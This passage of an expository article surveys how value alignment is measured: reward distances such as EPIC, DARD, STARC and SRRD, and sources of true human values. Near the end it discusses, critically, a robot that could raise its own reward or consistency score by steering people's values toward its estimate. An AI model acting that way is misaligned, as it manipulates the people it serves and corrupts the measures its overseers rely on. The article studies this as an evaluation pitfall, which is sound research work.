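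The result also applies only to the conditions and time of the test. Brown and colleagues assume a robot whose behaviour depends on its current state. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a broader model, in which behaviour can also depend on the history of the interaction and on other information available to the system. Such a system could answer every question correctly and then act differently once the history changed. People's values also change. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of alignment research, argues that no system stays aligned forever and that each needs regular monitoring for as long as it is in use.

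## Comparing whole reward functions

A robot can train a neural network to represent values instead of using a short list of weights. The network takes in a state, an action and the resulting state, and outputs a reward, without anyone having named the goals. Its parameters aren't weights on goals, and two networks can compute the same function with quite different parameters, so an experimenter can only compare the rewards they output.

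The experimenter could still train a policy on the learned reward function and measure the policy's regret, but low regret in one setting doesn't guarantee low regret in another. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that shares a person's first choice among three places but ranks the other two in the wrong order. If someone blocks the way to the best place, the robot goes to the worst. Comparing the reward functions directly would have exposed the error.

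### Different numbers, same preferences

Suppose a robot carries gold from a mine to a base. At each step it either stays where it is or crosses to the other place. The person's true reward is 1 for each arrival at the base, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor, γ (gamma), of 0.9.

| Step | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mine to mine | 0 | 0 |
| Mine to base | 1 | 20 |
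| Base to mine | 0 | −20 |
| Base to base | 0 | −2 |

The two columns rank every policy the same way, even though their numbers look very different. A robot that starts at the mine and keeps crossing back and forth earns a total of 5.26 under the true reward and 10.53 under the learned one. If it crosses once and stays at the base, it earns 1 and 2, and if it never leaves the mine, it earns 0 under both. The learned total is always twice the true total. If the robot started at the base, every learned total would be 20 less than twice the true total, which wouldn't affect the ranking.

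The learned reward function differs from the true one by two changes. One is positive scaling, which multiplies every reward by the same positive number (here, 2). The other is potential shaping, which gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adjusts the reward for moving from s to s′:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here a is the action. In the example, the mine has a potential of 0 and the base has a potential of 10. Before doubling, arriving at the base adds 9, leaving it subtracts 10, and staying there subtracts 1. Over a long trajectory these amounts cancel, except for the potential of the starting state, which the robot can't change. Designers often add shaping deliberately to speed up learning by giving the robot hints along the way. Gleave and colleagues build on a 1999 result by Ng, Harada and Russell, who showed that any other kind of addition would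 change the best policy for some reward function in some environment.

Straight-line distance is a poor way to compare reward functions because it can be tiny even when the preferences are opposite, as Skalse, Motwani and colleagues point out in *STARC* (2023). If one function multiplies the true rewards by 0.001 and another by −0.001, their outputs are almost identical, but they rank all policies in opposite orders.

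A better measure would give a distance of zero to any two reward functions that represent the same preferences. Mathematicians call this kind of measure a pseudometric. In a pseudometric, the distance from anything to itself is zero, the distance is the same in both directions, and going from x to z by way of y is never shorter than going directly. Unlike an ordinary metric, a pseudometric also allows the distance between two different things to be zero.

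The rule about detours lets an experimenter compare learned functions with a stand-in when the true reward is hard to measure. The experimenter builds the stand-in once and shows that it is within, say, 0.05 of the true reward. Any learned function within 0.10 of the stand-in must then be within 0.15 of the true reward.

### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues propose a pseudometric called EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It first converts each reward function to a canonical form, a standard version that is the same however the function has been shaped:

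C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

E is the average over states S and S′ and an action A, each drawn independently from a chosen distribution. The first average estimates how much potential the robot gains by arriving at s′, and the second estimates how much it loses by leaving s. Adding the first and subtracting the second cancels the shaping, and the last term removes any constant.

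In the mine example, the learned reward averages 10 for steps from the mine, −11 for steps from the base and −0.5 overall. The canonical reward for crossing to the base is therefore 20 + 0.9 × (−11) − 10 − 0.9 × (−0.5), or 0.55. The next table adds a mistaken reward function that gives a reward of 1 for each step spent waiting at the base.

| Step | True reward, canonical | Learned reward, canonical | Reward for waiting, canonical |
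|---|---|---|---|
| Mine to mine | −0.275 | −0.55 | −0.225 |
| Mine to base | 0.275 | 0.55 | 0.225 |
| Base to mine | 0.225 | 0.45 | −0.725 |
| Base to base | −0.225 | −0.45 | 0.725 |

The shaping has gone, and the learned column is exactly twice the true one. EPIC then removes the scale by computing the Pearson correlation ρ between two canonical columns and converting it to a distance:

D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

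The distance is 0 for a perfect match, about 0.71 for unrelated rewards and 1 for exact opposites. The distance between the true and learned rewards is 0, although it would have been 0.29 without the canonical form. The distance between the true reward and the reward for waiting is 0.83.

In a larger environment, the experimenter calculates the correlation over a sample of transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the state that follows. The distribution that supplies the sample is called the coverage distribution, and EPIC's guarantee depends on it. Gleave and colleagues prove that a robot acting optimally on a learned reward function has a regret of at most

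16 · K · ‖R‖₂ · D / (1 − γ)

where ‖R‖₂ measures the size of the true rewards. K is large if the optimal policies for the true and learned rewards often make transitions that the coverage distribution rarely includes. The bound holds even in an environment the experimenter never tested, provided K covers the transitions made there. It can be very loose, though. In the mine example, with all four steps equally likely in the sample, the number multiplying D is in the hundreds. No policy can lose more than 5.26, so the bound has no force unless D is below about 0.02.

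EPIC did much better in practice than the bound suggests. Gleave and colleagues trained policies in a simulated maze, where a point has to get round a wall, and compared the distances with the true reward each policy earned.

| Reward function | EPIC distance, random movement | EPIC distance, expert movement | EPIC distance, mixture | True reward earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 |
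| Learned from reward labels | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 | −5.5 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.06 | −5.6 |
| Learned from demonstrations, using states only | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.40 | −27.3 |
| Learned from demonstrations, using states and actions | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.89 | −30.7 |
| "Mirage" | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.40 | −30.4 |

The four learned functions fall into two groups, and the two with small distances also did far better when the wall was moved. Four functions is a small sample, but the gap between the groups is large.

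Gleave and colleagues designed the Mirage reward function to defeat the method. It matches the true reward everywhere except near one spot, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. Random movement and an expert's route both rarely reach that spot, so the measured distance from the true reward is small, but a policy trained on Mirage performs very badly. Mixing the two kinds of movement exposes the problem by reaching the spot more often, since the expert gets around the wall and random steps then lead away from the goal.

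### Using only steps that can happen

EPIC's canonical form needs a reward for moving from any state to any other. On a map of 20 by 20 tiles, like the one in the Scout Exploration Game, there are 160,000 such moves. A robot that moves one tile up, down, left or right at a time can make only 1,520 of them. Gleave and colleagues deliberately include the impossible moves because they might become possible in a different environment.

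*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* argues that this is a mistake for learned rewards. A home robot never sees itself teleport across a room, so its reward function has had no training on that event and may give it any number at all. The paper's alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), uses a transition model, which predicts where an action is likely to lead:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

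S′ is now a state that could follow s, and S″ is one that could follow s′. The averages therefore use steps near the transition in question. The second stage is the same Pearson distance as in EPIC. In the paper's experiments, DARD predicted the performance of trained policies better than EPIC did in two simulated settings, one with several agents navigating around each other and one with a robot arm.

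DARD doesn't remove impossible steps completely. Its last term pairs S′ with S″, but S″ was chosen as a successor of s′, so the step from S′ to S″ may be impossible. Skalse and colleagues give an example with three states that always follow one another in a fixed cycle. Two reward functions give zero reward to every possible step and differ only on impossible ones. They rank all policies the same, but DARD gives them a distance above zero. The DARD paper also doesn't prove a bound on regret.

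### STARC and its two bounds

Skalse and colleagues describe a family of distances called STARC, for Standardised Reward Comparison. Every member follows the same recipe:

1. Convert each reward function to a canonical form.
2. Divide the result by its size, unless it is zero everywhere.
3. Measure the distance between the two results.

A canonical form for STARC must remove two differences that can't affect the ranking of policies. One is potential shaping, and the other is how reward is split among an action's possible outcomes when the average stays the same. For example, if a gripper succeeds half the time, a reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure has the same average as a reward of 5 for either outcome. STARC's canonical forms must treat these as equal, but those of EPIC and DARD don't.

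Skalse and colleagues' main example of such a form is

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

S′ is a state that the action might lead to, and V(s) is the expected total reward from s onwards under a fixed policy. The policy doesn't have to be good and can even act at random. In the mine example, V is 2.75 at the mine and 2.25 at the base under a random policy. The formula then gives the same four numbers as EPIC's canonical form, because every step is possible and the random policy makes each choice equally often.

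The distance is zero exactly when two functions rank all policies alike in the environment being studied. To state the bounds, let J₁(π) be the expected total of policy π under the true reward R₁, and let J₂(π) be its expected total under the learned reward R₂. If the learned reward rates π₂ at least as highly as π₁, then

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂)

The left side is the true reward lost by switching from π₁ to π₂. The bracket on the right is the gap between the best and worst possible policies, and U is a constant that doesn't depend on the reward functions. This upper bound covers any change of policy that the learned reward favours, so it still applies when training stops before finding the best policy. EPIC's original bound compares only optimal policies.

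The lower bound means that, for some pair of policies, the loss is at least L · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d, where L is another constant. A large STARC distance therefore means that the learned reward rates at least one seriously harmful change of policy as acceptable. Any other pseudometric with both bounds agrees with STARC to within constant factors.

EPIC lacks an upper bound of this kind because its bound is relative to the size of the rewards instead of the gap between the best and worst policies. If every policy earns between 99 and 100, losing 1 means going from the best policy to the worst, even though 1 is small compared with the rewards.

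Gleave and colleagues show that no reward distance can set a lower limit on regret in every environment. When the next state is random whatever the robot does, all policies earn the same reward, so regret is always zero. STARC avoids this problem by assuming a fixed environment, so its guarantee applies only in that environment. EPIC is more useful than STARC for an experimenter who doesn't know where the robot will work.

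To see how well the distances track regret, Skalse and colleagues generated random environments with 32 states and 4 actions and compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions.

| Distance | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|
| EPIC | 0.778 |
| DARD | 0.782 |
| STARC, same way of measuring size and distance as EPIC | 0.856 |
| STARC, using summed absolute differences | 0.873 |

The improvement is moderate. These figures cover only the regret of optimal policies, so they don't directly test STARC's broader bounds. How the last two steps are done can matter more than the canonical form. With different measures of size and distance, the correlation for EPIC's canonical form fell to 0.052.

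Estimating the distance is harder in a realistic task. In Reacher, a simulation in which a two-jointed arm reaches for a target, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between the true reward and a shaped copy of it, although the correct distance is 0. They estimated that the exact opposite of the true reward was 1.71 away, when it should have been 2. Sampling noise seems to have pulled both estimates towards 1.41, the distance between unrelated rewards. The estimates still put the reward functions in the expected order, but an experimenter could learn very little from a single estimate of 0.9.

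### Working from a small sample

A robot that learns from a few demonstrations observes only a small fraction of the possible transitions. In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) show how badly this affects EPIC. They randomly shaped the same eight-state reward function 1,000 times and calculated the canonical value of one transition each time. The value should have stayed the same, and it did when they had every transition. Its standard deviation was 2.84 with about a third of the transitions missing and 7.36 with about 77% missing.

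Their Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) builds its averages from steps that follow one another in the data:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S₁) − R(s, A, S₂) − γR(S₃, A, S₄) + γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) − γR(S₂, A, S₆) + γR(S₃, A, S₆) − γ²R(S₄, A, S₅)]

S₁ is the set of states that follow s′, and S₂ is the set that follow s. S₃ is the set of all starting states in the sample. S₄, S₅ and S₆ are the sets of states that follow those in S₃, S₁ and S₂, respectively. The first three averages serve the same purpose as in EPIC, but they leave some shaping behind because the sets of states differ. The other four cancel the remaining shaping. Nyanhongo and colleagues also prove that regret approaches zero as the SRRD distance does.

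When transitions are missing, some shaping could remain, and SRRD's calculated worst case is a third of EPIC's and half of DARD's. But these figures are the remaining shaping divided by the number of terms in each formula, which is eight for SRRD and four for the others. Without that division, the bounds for SRRD and DARD would be equal.

The experiments by Nyanhongo and colleagues are better evidence. On a 20-by-20 grid, they compared samples from a reward function with samples from a shaped copy of it, so the correct distance was zero. SRRD approached zero with fewer transitions than EPIC or DARD needed. When the robot could move only to neighbouring tiles, EPIC did almost as badly as correlating the rewards without first putting them in canonical form.

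They also used the distances to identify which of several agents had produced a reward function, by finding the most similar functions among labelled examples. Across seven domains and four kinds of reward, SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of 28 cases and than DARD in 24. The margins were often small. In robot manipulation, when one method was used to learn rewards from demonstrations, accuracy was 91.8% with SRRD, 87.1% with EPIC and 85.9% with the plain correlation.

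STARC wasn't among the methods tested. Nyanhongo and colleagues object that it needs V, the expected total reward under a fixed policy. Calculating V takes repeated passes through the environment or, in large tasks, a separately trained neural network. They argue that this can take as much computation as learning a policy, which these distances are meant to avoid. The objection is fair when comparing hundreds of reward functions, since each needs its own V, but it matters less for a handful because estimating the value of a random policy is usually easier than finding a good one. SRRD also takes more computation than EPIC, and without a direct comparison with STARC, we can't tell how much accuracy SRRD loses by avoiding V.

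### How researchers use the distances now

Work from 2026 still relies mainly on EPIC. *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it to score rewards inferred from demonstrations. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses it to score rewards from models that process images and text, and reports that fine-tuning brought these rewards closer to the true reward. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) calculates EPIC directly from a Pearson correlation, which is possible when rewards depend only on the state.

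*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) tests systems in which a language model writes a reward function, trains a simulated robot on it and then revises it. On one group of tasks, the best functions had EPIC distances of about 0.2 to 0.3 from the reference reward supplied with the task, compared with 0.65 for random functions. But among these functions, distance was almost unrelated to how well the trained robot scored, with rank correlations of −0.08 for that group and 0.08 for another. Revision also didn't bring the functions closer to the reference. In the first group, the distance fell significantly in only 1 of 40 combinations of method and task, and rose in 10.

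This doesn't contradict EPIC's theory, which concerns optimal policies. The robots trained for a limited number of steps, so a reward function that was easy to learn from had an advantage. EPIC removes shaping, which is one of the main things that make learning easier. The sampled transitions also came only from competent policies, and similarly narrow coverage hid the flaw in Mirage. Even so, a small EPIC distance is weak evidence that a reward function will train a robot well in a fixed number of steps.

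### What they offer a human-robot experiment

All these distances require the true reward function to score inferred values. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, note that reward learning is most useful when nobody can write the true reward down, and that EPIC alone then provides little information about accuracy. An experimenter can still measure the distance between two learned functions, but both may contain the same mistake.

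When the true reward is known, as in a simulation or a game with assigned values, a whole-function distance is most useful if the robot has learned a neural network, has an unreliable planner, or will later work somewhere else. For a robot doing one known task with a good planner, regret is easier to interpret. The bounds limit what could go wrong with an optimal policy or in the worst case, but a participant experiences only the few plans the robot proposes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) calls a measure weak if it requires only the same best action and strong if it requires the whole reward structure to match. A robot can fail a strong measure because its reward differs from the user's in situations the user will never encounter.

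If the robot's values are a short weight vector, there is a simpler option. In the Scout Exploration Game, the features describe how things stand at the end of the game, so each plan gets a single score and there is no step-by-step shaping to remove. For a single choice like this, two scoring rules express the same preferences if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. The experimenter can therefore score a varied set of plans with both weight vectors and correlate the results:

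ρ = (w · Σw*) / √((w · Σw)(w* · Σw*))

Here w is the inferred vector, w* is the true one, and Σ is a table of how much each feature varies across the plans and how much each pair varies together. If all features vary equally and independently, ρ equals the cosine between the two vectors, so comparing whole functions adds no information.

When those conditions fail, ρ avoids several of cosine's problems. Changing a feature's units doesn't affect ρ, because the resulting changes in w, w* and Σ cancel out. ρ also doesn't depend on how an estimate divides weight between two features that always rise and fall together by equal amounts.

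The score still depends on the set of plans. If devices vary more across the plans than the other features do, an error in the weight on devices affects ρ more. This can reverse the ranking of two estimates, just as counting devices in pairs did with cosine.

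## Where the true values come from

Every score described so far compares the robot's estimate with a set of true values. Experimenters can assign these values to a participant, give them to a simulated person, ask a real person to state them, or infer them from the person's choices. If these values are wrong, an accurate robot can score lower than one whose estimate contains the same errors.

### Assigned values

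In the Scout Exploration Game, the experimenters know the true weights exactly. Random assignment also means the commanders who received explanations didn't happen to care more about bombs than the others. Yuan and colleagues present the weights as the commander's mission, which fairly describes some real jobs. A commander may have orders to hurry even if they would prefer not to, and a robot that learns those orders has learned the right thing.

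The participant still has to understand the weights, accept them and apply them to every route. If the participant fails at any of these, the robot's score drops. Suppose a participant receives the hurried commander's weights, (0.6, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1), but is unwilling to walk past a bomb and answers as if the weights were (0.3, 0.1, 0.5, 0.1). A robot that inferred this second vector perfectly would have a cosine of 0.77 with the assigned values, the same as a robot that had learned nothing.

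The checks in the game don't rule this out. The rules test had multiple-choice questions about the game's flow, rules and interface, and the attention checks covered similar topics. Someone could answer all of them correctly and still ignore the weights. The students received course credit for taking part, not for playing well. Paying them according to the overall score on their screen would have given them a reason to accept the mission.

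Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, take more care over this step. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a system on people's judgements of its behaviour.) Their participants learn a delivery game in which, for example, each move loses 1 point, a coin earns 1 and reaching the destination earns 50. They practise driving the vehicle on maps that each teach one or two rules, then say which of two short routes they prefer. A survey afterwards tests whether they understood the task and paid attention. Because the researchers know the reward function they taught, they can calculate how well it predicts the answers before using any algorithm to infer it, and so identify mismatches that the algorithm didn't cause.

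A similar check for the Scout Exploration Game would need three short tasks. In the first, commanders would restate the weights from memory, to test whether they had understood them. In the second, they would choose between pairs of plans with each plan's scores on the four goals displayed, to test whether they accept and apply the weights. In the third, they would see the same plans only as lines on the map, to test whether they can also judge how well a route serves each goal. The experimenter could then fit weights to the choices from the second task and compare the robot's estimate with both the fitted and the assigned weights. The robot in the example above would get 0.77 against the assigned weights and 1 against the fitted ones, so the mismatch must come from the participant.

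### Simulated people

A simulated person consists of a value vector, usually drawn at random, and a rule for turning it into choices, usually the noisy-choice model. An experimenter can test two algorithms on the same thousand simulated people, who don't get tired or remember earlier questions. An algorithm that can't recover their value vectors is unlikely to do better with real people.

The test becomes circular when the robot interprets the answers with the same model that produced them. As long as the answers can distinguish between the candidate vectors, Bayes' rule will eventually lead the robot to the right one. The experiment shows how quickly this happens, but it can't show whether real people choose the way the model assumes. For example, a commander might refuse any plan that inspects fewer than half the devices and otherwise take the fastest route. No set of weights describes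 this rule, because the number of devices inspected matters only until it reaches half. If every simulated commander follows a weighted sum, the experiment doesn't test whether the robot can learn a rule like this.

Li and colleagues' 2026 paper on belief-driven value alignment makes the simulated human more realistic in two ways. The human chooses actions with some randomness and has to infer what the robot believes about the human's preferences from the robot's actions. Earlier algorithms often assumed that people always choose the best action and can see the robot's beliefs exactly. To infer those beliefs, the simulated human uses a particle filter, which keeps 100 guesses about them, gives more weight to those that predicted the robot's latest action, and replaces the poor guesses with copies of the good ones.

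Li and colleagues test the algorithm in two small worlds. In ChefWorld, the human has a dish in mind and the robot helps choose the ingredients. In GridWorld, both move around a grid where the human likes some marked points and dislikes others. The true values are the preferences that the experimenters gave the simulated human. In ChefWorld, the score is the probability that the robot assigns to the true preference. In GridWorld, it is the average distance between the candidate value vectors and the true one, weighted by the probability that the robot assigns to each candidate. The hurried commander's vector and the bomb-wary commander's are 0.65 apart, so a robot that was 80% sure of the first and 20% sure of the second would score 0.2 × 0.65, or 0.13, if the first was correct. Li and colleagues also report the reward that the human and robot collect together.

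An older algorithm that assumes perfect rationality did worst in both worlds, because a single slip could make it discard the correct preference. The new algorithm did best, but its assumptions were also the closest to the simulator's. The simulator generates the human's actions with the same choice formula, and the same β, that the robot uses for inference. The one mismatch is that the human acts on an estimate of the robot's belief, while the robot assumes this estimate is correct. The results therefore show that assuming perfect rationality hurts performance when people are noisy in the way the model describes, but they don't show that people are noisy in that way.

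Li and colleagues also varied β in ChefWorld. At β = 0.5, the human acted so randomly that the robot never settled on a preference. The human's estimate of the robot's belief became accurate after about 260 steps at β = 1, 140 at β = 5 and 80 at β = 10. But the robot ended up more confident of the true preference at β = 5 than at β = 10, which they attribute to highly rational humans choosing fewer informative actions. Changing β changed both the human and the robot's model of the human, so this experiment doesn't test what happens when the robot gets β wrong.

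A more demanding test would generate choices with one model and infer values with another, then report how fast the score falls as the two models diverge. Suppose the hurried commander's β is really 2.5 and the robot assumes 5. The commander picks the dash over the sweep about 60% of the time, so the robot infers that the dash is better by 0.08, half the true difference of 0.16. Experimenters should also include people who follow thresholds or other rules outside the robot's model, and should eventually use real choices. The driving tests by Brown and colleagues showed that a method that works perfectly on simulated people can do much worse on real ones.

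### Stated values

The most direct way to find out what people value is to ask them. In *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2023), 12 engineering students completed three simulated missions in which they searched a town for threats. Before each mission, they set a slider to weigh protecting a soldier's health against saving time. This gives the participants' own values without relying on a model of how people choose.

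However, a slider always produces an exact number, even if the person has only a rough idea of their priorities. A setting of 63% might mean "somewhat more than half", and the same person might choose 55% the next day. Bhat and colleagues' design offers a partial remedy, because the spread among a student's three settings gives an idea of how precise each one is. (Playing the missions could also have changed the students' minds.)

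With more than two goals, the order in which somebody moves the sliders can change the result. In the Scout Exploration Game, for example, moving one slider rescales the others. Suppose all four start at 25% and a participant wants 60% for time and 20% for devices.

| | Time | Exploration | Devices | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets time first, then devices | 55% | 12% | 20% | 12% |
| Sets devices first, then time | 60% | 15% | 11% | 15% |

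Devices come second in one case and last in the other, although the participant made the same two settings. Participants can avoid this by locking each slider after setting it, but some will forget. Typing in numbers and correcting the total at the end would be safer.

The order of items on the page can also affect people's answers, since they may pay more attention to whatever comes first. Shuffling the list for each question stops the same item from benefiting every time, though it doesn't remove the effect. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), which asked people to choose between kidney patients, shuffled the order of the patients' features and sometimes swapped which patient appeared on the left.

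Wording also affects answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught different groups the same reward function and changed only the question that followed each pair of routes. In some settings, this shifted people's preferences significantly towards the model the question was designed to encourage.

What people say can also differ from what they choose. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that people may answer a questionnaire in ways that make them look good. They also found that priorities changed with the setting, such as healthcare or education, so a general statement of someone's values may not predict their decisions in a particular task. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people to decide which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and later asked those who had completed all five sessions to score and rank the eight patient features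 by importance. They found differences between these self-reports and the importance of each feature learned from the choices.

A difference of this kind doesn't prove that the person was wrong about their own values. They may have described how they think kidneys should be allocated, then taken shortcuts when faced with 60 comparisons in a row. An experimenter can show them a choice that their stated weights would reverse and ask whether they want to change the choice or the weights.

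### Values inferred from choices

An experimenter can also collect many choices from a person, find the weights that explain them best and treat those weights as true. This can work even if the person doesn't know their own priorities, but the experimenter has to know how priorities turn into choices.

Suppose two clips from the delivery game each show three moves. In the first, the vehicle collects a coin while driving away from its destination, which earns −3 + 1 = −2 points. In the second, it drives straight towards the destination without arriving, which earns −3. Someone who adds up the points prefers the first clip, but someone who judges the driver's decisions prefers the second, because the detour will lose more points than the coin adds. If the experimenter assumes that the person judging decisions is adding up points, their choice looks like a mistake or a dislike of coins.

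Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues show that people can switch from one way of judging to the other while the reward function stays the same. In an experiment with 124 people, they gave one group each clip's point total and another group its regret, meaning how far the decisions in the clip fall short of the best possible ones. Each group's answers fitted the corresponding choice model significantly better than those of a control group that saw neither number. Teaching groups of ten people to calculate one of these quantities also worked. But when the researchers repeated the training and then asked about a different game, only the answers of people taught to add up points still fitted their model better than the control group's did.

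A better fit didn't guarantee better inferred values. People trained to add up points gave answers closer to the points model, but an algorithm using that model learned comparatively poor reward functions from those answers.

The experimenter also has to know which options the person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts with flashy packaging. A robot assumes the shopper also saw a cheaper, plainer packet with more peanuts. If the shopper never noticed that packet, the robot will draw the wrong conclusion about what the shopper likes.

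The same thing can happen with the two commanders. Suppose a robot thinks them equally likely and sees its commander choose the sweep. If the commander was choosing between the sweep and the dash, the probability that this is the bomb-wary commander rises to 75% at β = 5. But if the commander had overlooked the dash and was comparing the sweep with doing nothing, which is worth 0, the probability should rise only to 52%, because either commander would choose the sweep over doing nothing.

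In the paper's most extreme case, the person's choice looks like the worst possible one for their true reward function, and the robot updates strongly towards the opposite of what they want. Other mistakes about the options do much less damage, so the paper suggests that designers may be able to err deliberately towards the safer mistakes.

Side-by-side comparisons avoid much of this problem because the experimenter knows which options the person was choosing between. The problem remains with accept/reject feedback. When a commander in the Scout Exploration Game refuses a route, the program compares that route with alternatives from its own list, which the commander has never seen.

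Inferring the true values from a person's choices can also make an evaluation circular. If the experimenter and the robot both wrongly assume that people add up points, they will misread the same answers in the same way and agree. The experimenter can check for this by fitting the true values under several choice models and scoring the robot against each result. The experimenter can also test whether the robot predicts choices it hasn't seen, instead of comparing weights, although a missing goal or a change of mind can still affect those choices.

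### How high a perfect robot could score

People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so even a robot that had inferred someone's values perfectly would fail to match some of their answers. The highest score such a robot could get on average is called the noise ceiling. Experimenters can estimate it by asking each person the same questions more than once.

Keswani and colleagues measured how consistently 404 people chose between patients over three to five sessions, with up to three days between sessions. Each session had 60 comparisons, and the same six appeared twice in every session. On average, people departed from their own most common answer to these six 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient. A robot that always predicted each person's most common answer would therefore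 be right 80% to 94% of the time on these comparisons.

These figures are slightly too high, because the researchers identify the most common answer from the same answers they use to measure consistency. Someone who tossed a coin ten times would match their own most common result 62% of the time on average, not 50%. The easiest correction is to find the most common answer from some of the repeats and measure consistency on the rest.

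An experimenter can estimate a ceiling for weights too, by asking people to state them on two occasions. If the errors on the two occasions are independent and the score is a Pearson correlation, the ceiling is the square root of the correlation between the two sets of stated weights. For example, if the two sets correlate at 0.64, a robot that inferred the true weights perfectly would score only 0.8 on average against either set. A score of 0.75 would leave little room for improvement.

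The ceiling differs from person to person, which matters when experimenters compare groups. Keswani and colleagues used the same method for every participant, training a separate neural network on some of that person's choices and testing it on the rest. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the 153 least consistent people than for the 147 most consistent. In the Scout Exploration Game, asking commanders about a few routes twice would have helped to test whether explanations made their answers less noisy and so raised the ceiling.

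### A goal missing from the list

A robot can only give weight to goals that are on its list. Suppose a commander also cares about the scouts' safety, which isn't on the list, and the dash scores 0.9 on safety while the sweep scores 0.2. The commander's weights are 0.1 for time, 0.1 for exploration, 0.3 for devices, 0.1 for resources and 0.4 for safety. The dash has a weighted total of 0.53 and the sweep 0.46, so the commander picks the dash. On the four listed goals alone, the sweep would total 0.38 and the dash 0.17, so the robot can explain the choice only as noise or as a sign that its commander is in a hurry.

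This robot may keep predicting its commander's choices well as long as fast routes are also safe. Its mistake will become obvious only when the fastest route is dangerous. Scores that compare weight vectors can't detect the problem, because the commander's true values aren't in the task value space. Studies that use assigned or simulated values can't reveal it at all, because the experimenter who writes the list of values also decides that nothing else matters.

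The noise ceiling can partly test whether the list of goals is complete. If the best possible weights predict 75% of a person's choices and the ceiling is 90%, the model is missing something, which could be a goal, a threshold or an interaction between two goals. A model that reaches the ceiling may still omit a goal that rises and falls with one on the list, so the experimenter should include options that separate the two, such as routes that are fast but dangerous.

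To find out what to add, the experimenter has to let people answer in their own words. Keswani and colleagues chose their eight features after reviewing transplant practice and earlier studies, but they also asked people who finished all five sessions to describe how they had decided. If several people mention something that isn't on the list, the experimenter can add it and check whether predictions improve. Adding everything anyone might care about isn't a good solution, because some items may be irrelevant. For example, Shen and colleagues' participants didn't consider some of the 56 values, such as wealth and enjoying life, relevant to AI.

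### Values that change

A person who answers the same question differently on a later day might have made a slip or changed their mind. To tell these apart, an experimenter can compare how often people reverse their answers within a session and between sessions. If people reverse 10% of their answers within an hour and 16% over a week, the extra 6 percentage points are a rough estimate of real change. Keswani and colleagues' design would allow this comparison because each repeated question appears twice per session.

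The main test for change was to fit a separate model to each person's answers from each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less a person's two models agreed, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). Fitting eight weights to 60 answers leaves a lot of sampling error, so some disagreement would appear even if nobody had changed. But sampling error alone wouldn't grow with the number of days between sessions, so the trend is better evidence of change than the disagreement is. For the least consistent people, models trained on one session also made more errors the further ahead they predicted. This trend was significant for three of the four training sessions.

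Even when people's values really change, that doesn't settle which values are the true ones. People whose answers were consistent came to rely more on fewer features as the study went on. Keswani and colleagues point out that these people might have been working out what they really thought, in which case the later values are better, or they might have been tired, in which case the earlier ones are. The experimenter can't tell which from the choices alone, but could show people some of their conflicting answers, ask which they stand by and why, and record the date of every set of true values.

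The robot itself may also cause the change. *Coadaptive Value Alignment* (Tsoi, Hsiung and colleagues, 2026) proposes that robots should treat people's perceptions, expectations and values as responsive to the robot's behaviour. For example, a robot might detect that someone's trust is falling and work more slowly for a while to repair it. The robot would receive two rewards, one for progress on the task and one for the person's satisfaction, so it could influence its own reward by influencing the person. Tsoi and colleagues acknowledge that this ability allows manipulation, but argue that robots influence people anyway and that designers can build safeguards only if they model this influence.

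The evidence so far is preliminary. A group of students took turns driving a four-legged robot, either competently or incompetently as instructed, while others watched without knowing the instruction. The observers' ratings of competence had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the instructions. This shows that a robot's behaviour affects what people think of it, but not that the behaviour changes how much they care about time or safety.

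A robot that changes people's values can get a high consistency score by moving those values towards its own estimate. Suppose a commander starts at (0.6, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1), the robot infers (0.3, 0.1, 0.5, 0.1), and after an hour of its proposals the commander agrees with it. The estimate's cosine similarity is 1 with the commander's final values and 0.77 with the original ones. An experimenter should therefore measure people's values before and after the interaction, and compare any change with that of people who worked with a robot whose behaviour didn't depend on its estimate. Assigned values stay on the screen, so they don't have this problem as long as participants keep following them.

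### Groups whose members differ

A robot that serves several people may have no single value vector to match. If half of a team has the hurried commander's weights and half has the bomb-wary commander's, the average is (0.35, 0.15, 0.4, 0.1). With these weights, the sweep scores 0.57 and the dash scores 0.415. A robot could match the average perfectly and still choose the worse plan for half the team.

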